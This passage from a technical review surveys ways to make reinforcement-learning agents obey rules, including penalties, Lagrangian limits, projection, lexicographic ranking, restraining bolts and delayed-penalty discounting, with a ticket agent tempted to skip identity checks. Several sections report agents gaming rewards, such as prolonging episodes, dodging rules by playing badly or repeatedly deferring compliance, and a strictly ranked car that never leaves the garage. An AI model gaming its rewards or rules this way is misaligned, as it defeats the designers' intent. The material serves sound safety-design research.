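Moghimi and Ávila Pires also gave an agent separate budgets for different kinds of damage. On a harder version of CarGoal with three kinds of damage, this agent earned a return of 14.2 at a total cost of 12.5, while an agent with a single combined budget earned 12.5 at a cost of 17.2. They report that UCP matched or beat every established method on 22 tasks, but note that part of the gain comes from a stronger underlying learning algorithm. They have no proof that the method always finds the best permitted policy.

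### A heating system under three treatments

Few experiments compare a fixed penalty, a Lagrangian and direct enforcement with everything else held equal. Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026) did this in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* for programs that control heating, ventilation and air conditioning. The programs must keep every zone of a building within its comfortable temperature range. Their score is a weighted sum of comfort loss (0.6), energy cost (0.2) and carbon emissions (0.2), and lower is better.

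The learning agents used the same network and received the same information. One trained on the score, which gives comfort a fixed weight. Another used a multiplier that increased this weight whenever the average comfort loss exceeded a limit. The last used a projection that replaced each action with the nearest one that a model of the building predicted would keep the temperature in range. The table shows the total loss on buildings held out from training, in thousandths per step, with the part due to discomfort in brackets.

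| Training steps | Fixed penalty | Lagrangian | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 92.3 (21.9) | 93.2 (21.3) | 61.4 (0.14) |
| 400,000 | 49.9 (5.7) | 46.6 (2.2) | 43.7 (0.10) |
| 1.2 million | 48.7 (10.1) | 37.8 (0.6) | 40.0 (0.12) |
| 3 million | 47.1 (21.2) | 28.0 (1.6) | 57.2 (0.13) |

Early in training, the agents that had to learn the rule from penalties caused about 150 times as much discomfort as the projected agent. Occupants of a real building would have to endure that discomfort. With more training, the Lagrangian agent reached the lowest total loss, while the projected agent kept the rooms comfortable but began to waste energy. Chen and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that the learning algorithm credits the action the agent proposed instead of the corrected action the building received.

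The Lagrangian agent never met its limit on the held-out buildings. The limit was 0.3 in the table's units, and discomfort was twice that after 1.2 million steps and about five times that at the end. The agent's multiplier was still rising and had reached 61 in one run and 50 in the other. Ramirez and colleagues say that a multiplier that never stops growing often means the agent can't satisfy the constraint. During training, this agent got below the limit only when the simulated building was almost empty.

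The fixed penalty was large enough that the best policy under it would have followed the rule, but the agent didn't find that policy. Chen and colleagues estimated the "shadow price" of comfort, which is how much the best achievable score improves for each unit by which the designer relaxes the rule. (In the ticket example it is 0.2, because raising the limit by 0.01, from 10% to 11%, adds 0.002 to the reward.) The fixed weight on comfort was about four times the shadow price. They suspect that a single reward shared by all zones made it hard to learn which zone had caused a violation, and that the rising multiplier strengthened this signal. If so, a fixed weight of 30 might have worked about as well, but they didn't try one.

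The study included only two runs per method beyond 400,000 steps, so the later rankings are tentative. None of the learning agents was the best controller. On the competition's hidden buildings, the Lagrangian agent scored 0.035, while a program that used the building model to choose the cheapest permitted action at each step scored 0.012.

Projection needs a model that predicts which actions will break the rule. This is easy for the ticket agent, because software can block an account from opening without a completed check. It is much harder for rules about long-term or uncertain outcomes, such as a rule against causing complaints.

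A designer can also project a system's parameter updates, instead of its actions, into a permitted set. *Selection as Power* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026), from the AI lab of the bank Santander, describes a system that learns which of several agents should handle a financial task. Without limits, training repeatedly led it to choose the same agent every time. The method therefore moves the system's parameters back into the permitted set after each update, for example to cap any one agent's share of the work, and raises an alert when this happens. The experiments assume an evaluator that never makes mistakes.

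### Language models and organisations

*Safe RLHF* (2023), by Dai and colleagues, brought the Lagrangian method to language models. People compared pairs of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, so they didn't have to decide how much harm a helpful answer could justify. The researchers trained a reward model on the first set of judgements and a separate cost model on the second. They then trained a chat model to maximise reward while a multiplier kept the average cost within a limit. Because the limit applies to an average, the chat model could meet it while still giving a few very harmful answers among many harmless ones.

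More recently, Girgis and colleagues, among others, have adapted the multiplier, λ, to group-relative training. When the program adds reward and penalty before normalising, λ cancels out in groups where every attempt succeeds. The penalty then has the same effect in those groups at any λ above zero, so small adjustments to λ can't steer the model towards the limit. Normalising each term separately restores the multiplier's gradual effect.

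A limit is also easier for an organisation to set than a weight. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) propose one for a company's whole fleet of agents. The company maximises the expected value of completed tasks while keeping the expected number of violating tasks at or below a risk budget B. With B = 0.1, it accepts up to 0.1 expected violating tasks at any moment. If 100 tasks are running, that allows an average risk of 0.1% per task. If the fleet grows to 1,000 tasks, the average must fall to 0.01% to meet the same limit. A company that expects its fleet to grow might prefer to state the limit per task.

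The budget is for software that checks each proposed action while agents work, though a developer could use the same figure as d in training. Each rule j gives a probability π_j that the action would violate it, and the software combines them as

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)(1 − π₃)…

Two rules with violation probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 give v = 0.28, which is correct only if the violations are independent. The budget counts v at a task's last step, so it could miss earlier violations. One of the paper's example rules gives a probability of 1 when an agent is about to read personal data without a prior check. If the software let that action through and the agent finished by saving a harmless file, the rule would give 0 at the last step. The proposal is conceptual, and Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments.

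### When a fixed weight is good enough

Ramirez and colleagues favor constraints partly because they find a multiplier's step size easier to choose than a penalty weight. They trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%, and tried the same 20 numbers as penalty weights and as step sizes. Fifteen of the step sizes brought the average to within one percentage point of the target, and none of the weights did. The Lagrangian method reached 84% accuracy at the target, compared with 74% for the closest penalty weight, but took about 5% longer per run.

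They acknowledge that a finer search would probably have found a suitable weight between 1 and 2.15. They argue more generally that a poor step size makes training slow or unstable, whereas a poor weight changes the problem being solved. The heating study supports the claim that weights transfer badly. In a controller that plans with a building model, the best weight for the training buildings outperformed a strict constraint by 0.2% on those buildings but did 3.9% worse on 48 new ones, where comfort had a higher shadow price.

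The same study found that a penalty can work better than a strict constraint when comfort matters less. Chen and colleagues recalculated the scores with lower weights on comfort. Once the weight fell below the shadow price of about 0.15, meeting the requirement exactly was no longer worthwhile, and a suitable penalty beat the strict constraint by up to 28%. A penalty also gives the agent some guidance when no action can satisfy the rule, such as when a cold building is warming up, whereas a strict constraint needs a fallback.

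Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty also suits quantities without a clear threshold. They concede that constrained training can oscillate and that a model may meet a limit in training yet exceed it on new data. They reply that a fixed penalty offers no better protection against this.

Another drawback of a limit is that violations below it carry no penalty. If the company allows 10%, an agent that skips 3% of checks has a reason to skip more. The experiments above show this tendency, with CSPO's average costs on the four navigation tasks between 23.4 and 24.4 under a limit of 25. A company that could tolerate at most 10% but would much prefer 2% could add a small fixed penalty for every violation. The agent would then skip a check only when the gain exceeded that penalty, and the multiplier would still enforce the limit.

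## Ranking rules above the task

A company that never wants its agent to skip identity checks to close more tickets can rank the identity-check rule above the task. Under this lexicographic order, the company uses task reward only to choose between policies that tie for the fewest violations.

The company can rank the rule above the task without knowing how much compliance is possible. If every policy breaks the rule on at least 2% of tickets, no agent can meet a limit of 1%, but an agent trained with the ranking aims for 2%.

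### Choosing actions by rank

In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond, Griffin and Abate adapt Q-learning, a method in which the agent estimates how much future reward follows from each action. Their agent keeps a separate estimate, Qᵢ, for each objective i. Each step of training works as follows:

1. With a small probability that shrinks over time, the agent explores by acting at random.
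2. Otherwise, it finds the highest Q₁ among its actions and discards every action more than τ below it.
3. It filters the remaining actions by Q₂ in the same way, continues down the list, and picks at random from whatever is left.
4. It moves each Qᵢ towards the reward it just received plus the discounted best Qᵢ in the next state, considering only actions there that pass the filters for higher-ranked objectives.

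Because of the restriction in step 4, the agent's estimate of future task reward excludes reward it could get only by breaking the rule.

The number τ is the tolerance. Suppose the ticket agent can check a customer's identity by email or by phone, or skip the check, and has learned these estimates:

| Action | Compliance (Q₁) | Task reward (Q₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Email a code | −0.02 | 0.70 |
| Phone the customer | −0.03 | 0.75 |
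| Skip the check | −0.98 | 0.90 |

Both kinds of check comply fully, so their true compliance value is 0 and the difference of 0.01 is an estimation error. With τ = 0.02, the first filter removes skipping the check and the second removes emailing a code, so the agent phones the customer, which closes more tickets than emailing. With τ = 0, the agent emails a code because of the estimation error. Learned estimates almost never tie exactly, so without a tolerance the task would hardly ever influence the agent's choice. With τ = 1, skipping the check passes the first filter, and the agent chooses it because it has the highest task reward.

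Skalse and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds a lexicographically optimal policy in finite problems if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and τ is smaller than the difference in value between any two actions. The condition on τ presumably ignores differences of zero, since it would otherwise rule out ties, the only cases where a lower objective matters. A designer usually can't know the smallest nonzero difference in advance.

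For any other τ, they prove that the agent loses at most τ/(1 − γ) on the first objective. At τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this limit is 1, or one whole violation, because the agent can use up the tolerance again at every step. A similar bound holds for the second objective but not for the third or lower ones.

They also suggest setting the tolerance as a proportion of the best value when the scale of the reward is unknown. This seems unsuitable for violation penalties, because the best value is 0 wherever the agent can comply fully, so the tolerance is also 0.

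Another version of the method adjusts the policy directly. It optimises the first objective, then the second, while Lagrange multipliers keep the first within τ of the level it reached. The researchers compared both versions with three constrained methods on simulated tasks. At a busy intersection, no algorithm had fewer collisions than an agent acting at random, but the agents with ranked objectives learned to reach their destination more often. The researchers describe this as failing gracefully. It could be a serious drawback for a compliance rule, because an agent that can't learn the rule carries on with the task.

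### Imitating a ranking with a large penalty

Standard training software maximises a single number, so a designer might prefer to use a very large penalty weight instead of a ranking. Suppose one policy earns more task reward than another but also breaks the rule more often. The more compliant policy has the higher return only if

λ > (difference in task reward) / (difference in expected violations)

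If task returns can differ by as much as 100 and expected violations by as little as 0.01 per episode, the penalty weight λ must exceed 100/0.01 = 10,000 to guarantee the same choice as ranking the rules above the task.

A much smaller weight is enough to rank individual episodes. A clean episode has at least one fewer violation than any episode that breaks the rule, so any λ above 100 gives it a higher score. But the agent maximises an average, and the average violation counts of two policies can differ by much less than 1, for example if one breaks the rule in 3% of episodes and the other in 4%.

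If the numbers of states and actions are finite, some λ is always large enough to reproduce the strict ranking, because there is a smallest nonzero difference in expected violations between policies that don't randomise. When choices are continuous, there may be no such λ. Suppose a car gains x by driving at speed x and has a collision with probability x². The return x − λx² is highest at x = 1/(2λ), so the car always moves a little, however large λ is, whereas a strict ranking would keep it still.

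With several ranks, the weights grow exponentially. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler) cites a 1983 result by Sherali and Soyster that weights of 1, b, b² and so on reproduce a ranking if b is large enough, though the car example shows that this needs further conditions. If b is 10,000, the third weight is 100 million. The 32-bit floating-point numbers common in neural networks are 8 apart at that size, so adding a task reward of 1 to such a penalty leaves it unchanged.

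Even a penalty of 10,000 makes learning difficult. If two policies each break the rule in 1% of episodes, the penalty has a standard deviation of about 995 per episode. The agent would need about 8 million episodes under each policy to detect a difference of 1 in their task rewards at two standard errors.

Group-relative training keeps the numbers small, but a large penalty still obscures differences in task performance. Suppose three attempts follow the rule and earn 100, 50 and 0, while a fourth earns 50 but breaks it. With a penalty weight of λ = 10,000, the three compliant attempts have advantages of 0.59, 0.58 and 0.57, so training barely distinguishes the best of them from the worst.

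### When a finite penalty is enough

The case for a large penalty is stronger when the agent can avoid violations altogether. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that must never enter certain failure states. A state is viable if an agent starting there can avoid failure forever. If a car is skidding towards a wall and can no longer avoid hitting it, its state is not viable, even though it hasn't crashed yet.

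An earlier result, from *Safe Value Functions* (2021), is that a large enough finite penalty gives the same solutions as an outright ban on failure. Massiani and colleagues extend this to agents that also receive a bonus for keeping their choices random, which many training algorithms use to encourage exploration. The agent maximises

return + α · (randomness) − p · (discounted failure cost)

where α, the temperature, sets the size of the bonus and p is the penalty. With this bonus, the best policy gives every action some probability, including disastrous ones, so no finite penalty makes it perfectly safe.

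Their theorem guarantees approximate safety instead. For any small δ, once p exceeds some finite threshold, the optimal policy gives any action that leads out of the viable states a probability of at most δ. Its other choices also come as close as the designer likes to those of the best policy under a ban. If δ is small enough, an agent that always takes the policy's most probable action is completely safe.

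The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and deterministic dynamics, so an action always has the same result in a given state. It describes the optimal policy, which training may not find. The limit δ applies to each choice separately. If an agent faces one fatal option at each of 1,000 steps and takes it with probability 0.001 each time, it has a 63% chance of failing.

The theorem doesn't specify how large p must be. If the penalty applies only at the moment of failure, the required p grows exponentially with the number of steps an agent can spend in doomed states before failing, because discounting shrinks the penalty at each step. At γ = 0.9, a 20-step delay requires a penalty about 8 times as large. A higher temperature also requires a larger penalty. Massiani and colleagues warn that very large penalties can make neural-network training unstable.

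A test of the approach used a simulated one-legged robot, with a penalty of 500 for unhealthy states. At higher temperatures, the robot learned to hop forward in some training runs, while in others it learned to stand still and collect the reward for staying healthy.

### Tiered rewards

Designers can also attach rewards to groups of states. Zhou, Raman and colleagues, in *Tiered Reward*, sort states into obstacles, background and goals. For the ticket agent, an account opened without a check would be an obstacle, a ticket still in progress would be background, and a ticket closed after a check would be a goal. Obstacles and goals end the episode. The rewards must satisfy

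r_obstacle < r_background / (1 − γ) < r_goal

The middle term is the value of staying in the background forever. With γ = 0.9 and a background reward of −1, it is −10, so an obstacle reward of −11 and a goal reward of 0 qualify.

Under this condition, the optimal policy is Pareto-optimal. If another policy is at least as likely to have reached a goal by every time step and no more likely to have hit an obstacle, it must match the optimal policy exactly on both. The designer doesn't need to know how likely each action is to succeed. Putting the rewards in the right order isn't enough to guarantee Pareto-optimality. Zhou and colleagues sampled 1,000 reward functions for a small grid world in which lava earned less than background and background earned less than the goal, and 90.5% of them led to policies that were not Pareto-optimal.

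The guarantee does not ensure that the agent puts avoiding obstacles first. Suppose that, with the rewards above, a shortcut leads after one step to the goal with probability 0.9 and to an obstacle with probability 0.1. Its expected return is −1 − 0.9 × 0.1 × 11 = −1.99, if the agent receives the final reward once. A safe route that takes five steps earns about −4.10. The agent therefore takes the shortcut, which is Pareto-optimal because it reaches the goal sooner, but a company that ranked the rule first would choose the safe route.

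Adding tiers allows for subgoals, but each extra tier multiplies the required range of rewards by 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. In an example with six tiers, the rewards run from 0 to about −17,000.

### Safety, target and comfort

Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, divide a robot's requirements into safety, target and comfort. For a car on a race track, safety means not hitting the walls, the target is to finish a lap, and comfort includes smooth steering. Their method, HPRS, gives each state a score between 0 and 1 for every requirement (safety scores are always exactly 0 or 1). It then multiplies each score by the scores of all higher-ranked requirements. With one requirement of each kind, the total is

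Ψ = S + S·T + S·T·C

A safe car that is halfway round with a comfort score of 0.8 has Ψ = 1 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.9. If it hits a wall, Ψ falls to 0 and the episode ends. At each step the agent receives the change in Ψ, plus a base reward of 1 if it is at the target.

This gives the agent frequent feedback. Berducci and colleagues prove that it doesn't change which policy is optimal when rewards are undiscounted, using a theorem covered in the next section. The proof also implies that the method doesn't strictly rank safety above reaching the target. The base reward counts only reaching the target, so a policy that finishes the lap 90% of the time and crashes otherwise scores higher than one that finishes 85% of the time and never crashes.

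*HPRS* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on eight simulated tasks, including driving and walking. The method learned faster than two methods based on logical formulas and two weighted sums, and usually matched or beat rewards that experts had written for each task. The logic-based methods tended to produce agents that either rushed unsafely towards the target or were too cautious to finish. The weighted sums did well on some tasks but badly on others, such as two-legged walking. Adding comfort requirements improved comfort in every task. A trained policy also drove a one-tenth-scale car around a real track.

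The researchers reimplemented the rival methods themselves, so independent comparisons would be useful. Their main measure gives an episode 1 point for safety, 0.5 for reaching the target and up to 0.25 for comfort. Every safe episode therefore scores higher than any unsafe one, which can earn at most 0.75. But when scores are averaged over many episodes, a policy that sometimes crashes can rank above one that never does. A policy that reaches the target safely in 90% of episodes and crashes in the rest averages at least 1.35, while one that never crashes and never reaches the target averages at most 1.25.

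### Deriving penalties from a rule set

These methods must detect when the agent has broken a rule, which is easy for an identity check but harder for laws with exceptions and special definitions. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, gives the example of a traffic code that forbids proceeding at a red light but permits turning right if it is safe. Applying these rules also requires definitions that count turning right as proceeding, and perhaps moving within a metre of another object as unsafe.

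In norm-guided reinforcement learning, a separate program checks during training whether the agent's action is forbidden. It translates the current state into a list of facts, adds the rules and definitions, and passes them to a theorem prover, software that derives conclusions from logical statements. If the prover can derive that the action is forbidden, the agent receives a penalty. The logic allows exceptions, so a specific permission, such as permission to turn right, can override a general ban.

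Neufeld tested this on Pac-Man with rules that forbade eating ghosts, although eating them earns points. A weighted sum and a ranking led to the same policy. Neufeld also reports that the method works whatever the size of the penalty. That makes sense for a ranking, since multiplying every penalty by the same number doesn't change the order of policies. For a weighted sum, it can be true only if the weight changes to compensate.

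Checking each action in isolation isn't enough to enforce duties with deadlines, such as "send the notice before closing the ticket". A normative restraining bolt therefore describes each violation as a pattern of events over time. A small state machine tracks how much of the pattern has occurred, and the agent receives the machine's current state as an input. When the pattern is complete, the agent receives a penalty and the machine resets so that it can detect another violation.

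The original restraining bolt, from 2019, rewarded compliance instead of penalizing violations. Neufeld and colleagues explain that agents could then prolong an episode to collect more rewards. The clean-step bonus in Microsoft's Toolkit carries the same risk.

Restraining bolts can also represent contrary-to-duty obligations, which arise only after the agent breaks another rule. For instance, if the ticket agent opens an account without a check, it must report this to a supervisor. A method that only forbids violations gives no guidance after one occurs. With restraining bolts, failing to report is a separate violation with its own penalty, so the agent still has a reason to report.

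An earlier method calculated the exact penalties needed for a given ranking, but required up to 256 GB of memory for two rules in a small environment. The 2026 deep-learning version from Neufeld and colleagues searches for suitable penalties instead. For each set of rules, they tried 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000, training five agents per combination. For the ban on eating ghosts, the search produced a penalty of 1,637, although eating one earns only 200 points.

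They then trained 20 new agents for each rule set and tested each agent on 10,000 games. The table shows the averages for agents trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm.

| Rules | Ghosts eaten per game | Games in which the agent missed the deadline | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.64 | 73% | 85% |
| Never eat a ghost | 0.005 | – | 89% |
| Eat a ghost before scoring 100 | – | 5.6% | 83% |
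| Both, with the deadline ranked higher | 1.03 | 3.6% | 82% |
| Both, and stop for a turn after eating | 1.10 | 3.3% | 90% |

When the two rules conflict, the best an agent can do is eat exactly one ghost, and these agents came close. They also learned the contrary-to-duty obligation, and failed to stop only about three times for every 1,000 ghosts they ate.

The results depended heavily on the training algorithm. Under the same conflict, agents trained with DQN, another common method, missed the deadline in 41% of games but ate only 0.09 ghosts per game. So in about half their games they must have neither eaten a ghost nor scored 100 points, which means they avoided breaking the deadline rule by playing badly. DQN agents that learned from screen images handled single rules but failed on the conflict, which the researchers attribute to the delay before the penalty for missing the deadline.

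### When a ranking gives up too much

An agent that strictly ranks rules above its task gives up any amount of task reward for any reduction in violations, however small. Neufeld and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose highest priority is to avoid collisions. Every trip carries some risk, so the car never leaves the garage. If a software fault caused the ticket agent to skip one check in a million, a strict ranking would likewise make it refuse every ticket. With λ = 10,000, the expected penalty would be only 0.01 per ticket, and the agent would keep working.

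Something like this may have happened in an experiment by Skalse and colleagues, in which agents had to cross a grid with unsafe squares while random movements sometimes pushed them off course. The agent that filtered actions by rank was the safest but earned no reward. The two ranked agents that directly adjusted their policies earned the most reward and were about as safe as two of the constrained methods, so the outcome also depends on how the agent learns.

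One answer to the objection is to allow a small tolerance, τ. If τ is 0.001 and a trip carries a collision risk of 0.0001, driving passes the first filter and the car can leave the garage. But the designer then has to decide how much risk is acceptable, a decision that ranking was supposed to avoid, and must also account for the tolerance adding up over many steps.

Neufeld and colleagues propose a weaker ranking. They choose between trained agents using a score in which each rank counts b times as much as the one below. Their main experiments use b = 10, so one percentage point of compliance with the top rule is worth ten points of compliance with the next. In a test with two rules, raising b slightly improved compliance with the higher rule but made compliance with the lower one much worse. The score is another weighted sum, so it allows the trade-offs that a strict ranking forbids, but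 the designer can state them in terms of compliance rates, which are easier to judge than raw penalties.

The designer can also change the rule instead of weakening the ranking. A car cannot be certain to avoid every collision, but it can keep to the speed limit on every trip. If the top-ranked rule covers only conduct that the agent controls, many policies will comply perfectly, and the agent can choose the most useful of them. The identity check is already such a rule if it applies only to the agent's own actions. However, a car that obeys the speed limit can still hit someone, so rules about conduct may not prevent all the harm they are meant to prevent.

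## Penalties that arrive late or apply at different decision levels

When a review finds a skipped identity check weeks later, discounting can make the penalty too small to matter. A penalty that arrives after the episode has ended doesn't affect training at all.

### How delay weakens a penalty

Suppose skipping a check still gains 0.2 immediately but incurs a penalty of 0.5, and γ is 0.99. If the penalty arrives n steps later, its value at the moment of skipping is 0.5 × 0.99ⁿ.

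| Delay in steps | Value of a 0.5 penalty at the moment of skipping | Penalty needed to cancel the gain of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| 200 | 0.07 | 1.5 |
| 500 | 0.003 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 0.00002 | 4,600 |

A penalty of 0.5 is more than enough to deter skipping if it is immediate. It still deters skipping after a delay of 91 steps, but not 92.

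The designer could raise the penalty to just over 30 to allow for a 500-step delay, but she would need to know the delay in advance. If reviewers found a violation after 100 steps, the same penalty would be worth about 11 when the agent skipped the check. An agent that accidentally got 7% of its checks wrong would then do better to refuse every ticket, because its expected penalty would exceed its expected task reward of 0.7.

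She could instead raise γ. At γ = 0.999, a penalty of 0.5 deters skipping if it arrives within 915 steps. But the agent then has to estimate each action's effects over a much longer period that includes many unrelated events. In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary agent on the dungeon game NetHack with different discount factors. Its score rose as γ increased to 0.9995 and collapsed at higher values, probably because the estimated returns varied too much.

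If training can wait for the review, the program can look up the violation in its records and subtract the penalty from the reward at the step where the violation happened. The agent is then trained as if the penalty had arrived immediately. However, the developer must train on weeks-old attempts by an earlier version of the agent, and the current version may behave differently.

### Runs without discounting

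Developers often train language models without discounting within an episode. Basic group-relative training, for example, assigns one advantage to the whole episode, so a penalty at step 500 counts as much as one at step 1.

The important factor is where the episode ends. If the review takes place a month later, the designer has to extend the episode to include it, withhold the reward until the review is complete, or find an earlier signal that predicts its result.

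Even a penalty that arrives in time may teach the agent little if the program can't identify the action that caused it. This is the credit assignment problem. Suppose an episode has 50 tickets and the agent receives only the total reward at the end. Skipping one check lowers the expected total by 0.3 (a gain of 0.2 minus a penalty of 0.5), but chance differences in how many customers find their codes change the total by about 3. The agent would need about 930 episodes with the skipped check and 930 without it before the difference exceeded two standard errors. If the program scored each ticket separately, about 13 tickets with the check and 13 without would be enough. Li and Shi's method applies a penalty only to the tokens of the offending action, which avoids this problem provided the rule engine can identify that action.

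### Separate discount factors

A designer might discount task rewards with γ = 0.9, so that the agent learns quickly, and penalties with γ = 0.999. A penalty of 0.5 that arrives 500 steps after the agent skips is then worth 0.30 at the time of skipping, which is enough to deter skipping.

When penalties are discounted by a factor of 0.999 per step and rewards by 0.9, the balance between them depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Relative to a reward at the same step, a penalty 50 steps ahead weighs (0.999/0.9)⁵⁰, or about 185, times as much as an immediate penalty. This relative weight falls as the penalty gets closer, so the agent can make a plan that it later abandons.

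Suppose one ticket arrives at each step and skipping its check brings an immediate penalty of 0.1. The gain of 0.2 is larger, so the agent skips the current check. For a ticket 50 steps ahead, the gain is worth 0.001 now and the penalty 0.095, so the agent plans to perform that check. Its best plan is to skip the first seven checks and perform the rest, which is worth 0.35 more than performing every check. But when the eighth ticket arrives, the agent again compares an immediate gain of 0.2 with an immediate penalty of 0.1, and skips the check. At every step its plan is to start checking seven tickets later, so it never performs a check. By the agent's original calculation, skipping every check is worth 98 less than performing every check.

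This kind of reversal leads to more violations when penalties have a higher discount factor than task rewards, which is the choice a designer would make to keep late penalties from being discounted too heavily. If task rewards have the higher discount factor, the agent might plan to break the rule later but comply each time the moment comes.

Feinberg and Shwartz, in *Mixed Criteria*, study combined objectives of this kind, which no single discount factor can represent. In *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* (1994), they showed that even with finitely many states and actions, there may be no near-optimal stationary policy (one that uses the same rule at every step). In the ticket example, the best stationary policy is to perform every check, which is worth 0.35 less than the best plan. To follow the best plan, the agent must know how many steps have passed.

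*Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* (1995) extends the analysis to limits on costs. If at least one policy meets the limits, there is an optimal policy that becomes stationary and deterministic after some number of steps. Before that point, it may change from step to step and choose some actions at random.

### Weights that depend on history

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) uses procrastination to illustrate the same problem. At each step, an agent either plays, for a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, or works, for a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Always playing is worth 1.00 and always working 3.00. Playing once and then always working is worth 3.20, more than any other plan. The agent therefore plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. But it faces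 the same choice each day, so it ends up always playing, the worst of these options.

Pitis proves that this isn't just a poor choice of weights. Suppose a designer wants to combine several objectives and asks for the following:

- The agent's preferences obey the standard axioms of expected utility.
- The agent's preferences today about tomorrow's actions match the preferences it will have tomorrow.
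- If every objective is indifferent between two options, so is the combination.
- The method works for any set of objectives, and each objective has some influence.

No combination of objectives satisfies all of these if the objectives can have different discount factors and the reward depends only on the current state and action. In outline, the first and third requirements imply that the combined value is a weighted sum with constant weights w₁ and w₂. The second implies that the combination has a discount factor of its own, γ_Σ. Comparing values before and after one step then gives

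w₁γ₁ = w₁γ_Σ and w₂γ₂ = w₂γ_Σ

Since neither weight is zero, γ₁ and γ₂ must both equal γ_Σ, which contradicts the assumption that they can differ.

The solution is to let the weights depend on history. After each step, the program multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's own discount factor. This adds only one number per objective to the agent's state, like the violation budgets described earlier. In the ticket example, the relative weight of penalties roughly doubles after seven steps, so an immediate penalty of 0.1 counts as about 0.21. This exceeds the gain of 0.2, so the agent starts checking as planned.

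One drawback is that the relative weight keeps growing. After 100 steps it is about 34,000 times its original value, and the agent would give up almost any task reward to avoid a small penalty. More generally, the preferences at the first step determine the agent's behavior forever. Pitis suggests letting the original plan bind the agent for a fixed number of steps, or gradually reducing the influence of past preferences. With a fixed number of steps, the ticket agent would skip another seven checks after every reset.

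Ordinary weighted sums remain consistent if all objectives have the same discount factor. Using one high discount factor for both the reward and the compliance penalty seems simpler than maintaining weights that change with history.

### Value functions for different time scales

A high discount factor makes returns noisy, but the program can split the estimation into easier parts. A value function estimates the discounted future reward from each state. With γ = 0.9 it mostly reflects the next 10 steps, with 0.99 the next 100, and with 0.999 the next 1,000. The program can learn V₀.₉ first and then learn the differences

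D₁ = V₀.₉₉ − V₀.₉ and D₂ = V₀.₉₉₉ − V₀.₉₉

V₀.₉ + D₁ + D₂ equals V₀.₉₉₉, the value the designer wants. The program can learn each difference from one step to the next. For D₁, the update moves the estimate for state s towards

0.09 · V₀.₉(s′) + 0.99 · D₁(s′)

where s′ is the next state. The short-term part settles quickly because it depends on only a few steps, while the program can update the long-term parts more cautiously. For a penalty 500 steps away, about 99% of its effect on V₀.₉₉₉ is in D₂, so errors in estimating it don't disturb the short-term estimate.

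Because the agent acts on the sum of these parts, it still has a single discount factor and doesn't reverse its plans. This differs from learning one value function for rewards with γ = 0.9 and another for penalties with γ = 0.999. In the example with an immediate penalty of 0.1, a program that learned two such value functions would reinforce skipping at every ticket, since the gain from skipping always exceeds the penalty at that step.

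### Potential-based shaping

Splitting the value function doesn't help an agent that has rarely encountered a late penalty. A designer who knows that a skipped check leads to a penalty can give the agent an earlier signal by adding a shaping reward, an extra reward that guides learning. But careless shaping can change what the agent learns to do. In one case from the 1990s, an agent learning to ride a bicycle received a reward for progress towards its destination and learned to ride in circles.

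Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the final potential is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't change its starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the same. In an endless task with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, the final term shrinks to zero. Riding in a circle no longer pays, because the cyclist loses as much potential on the way out as it gains on the way back.

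Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the task, any other change to the reward can make a worse policy optimal, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number. The method described earlier that gives a car separate scores for safety, reaching the target and comfort relies on this theorem.

Suppose the ticket agent receives a penalty of 40 arriving 500 steps after it skips a check. At γ = 0.99, the penalty's discounted value when the agent skips the check is 0.26, which is enough to make checking the better choice. But an agent that has just begun training has not yet learned this. If the designer sets the potential to −40 × 0.99ᵏ when the penalty is k steps away, the agent receives a shaping reward of −0.26 as soon as it skips the check. The shaping reward is then zero until the penalty arrives, when a shaping reward of 40 cancels it, so the agent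 receives the penalty's whole effect at the step that caused it.

Potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is best, so it can't fix a penalty that is too small after discounting. When the penalty for skipping a check is 0.5 and arrives after 500 steps, skipping is the best policy with or without shaping. The designer could set a potential of −0.5 for as long as a skipped check remains undiscovered. The agent would lose 0.495 when it skipped the check, but then receive 0.005 at every step and another 0.5 at the end. After discounting, these later rewards exactly cancel the loss.

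The same thing happens if the episode ends before the review, because the final potential must be zero. If the designer leaves it at −0.5, the agent never recovers the lost reward, so she has added a real penalty for ending the episode with an undiscovered violation. The company may want this penalty, but the theorem then no longer guarantees that the best policy is unchanged.

The limitation also follows from Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, which shows that an agent using the potentials as its initial estimates of future reward makes the same updates throughout learning as one that receives the shaping rewards. Potential-based shaping therefore gives the agent a better starting guess about the consequences of its actions without changing its incentives.

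### Feedback after simulated consequences

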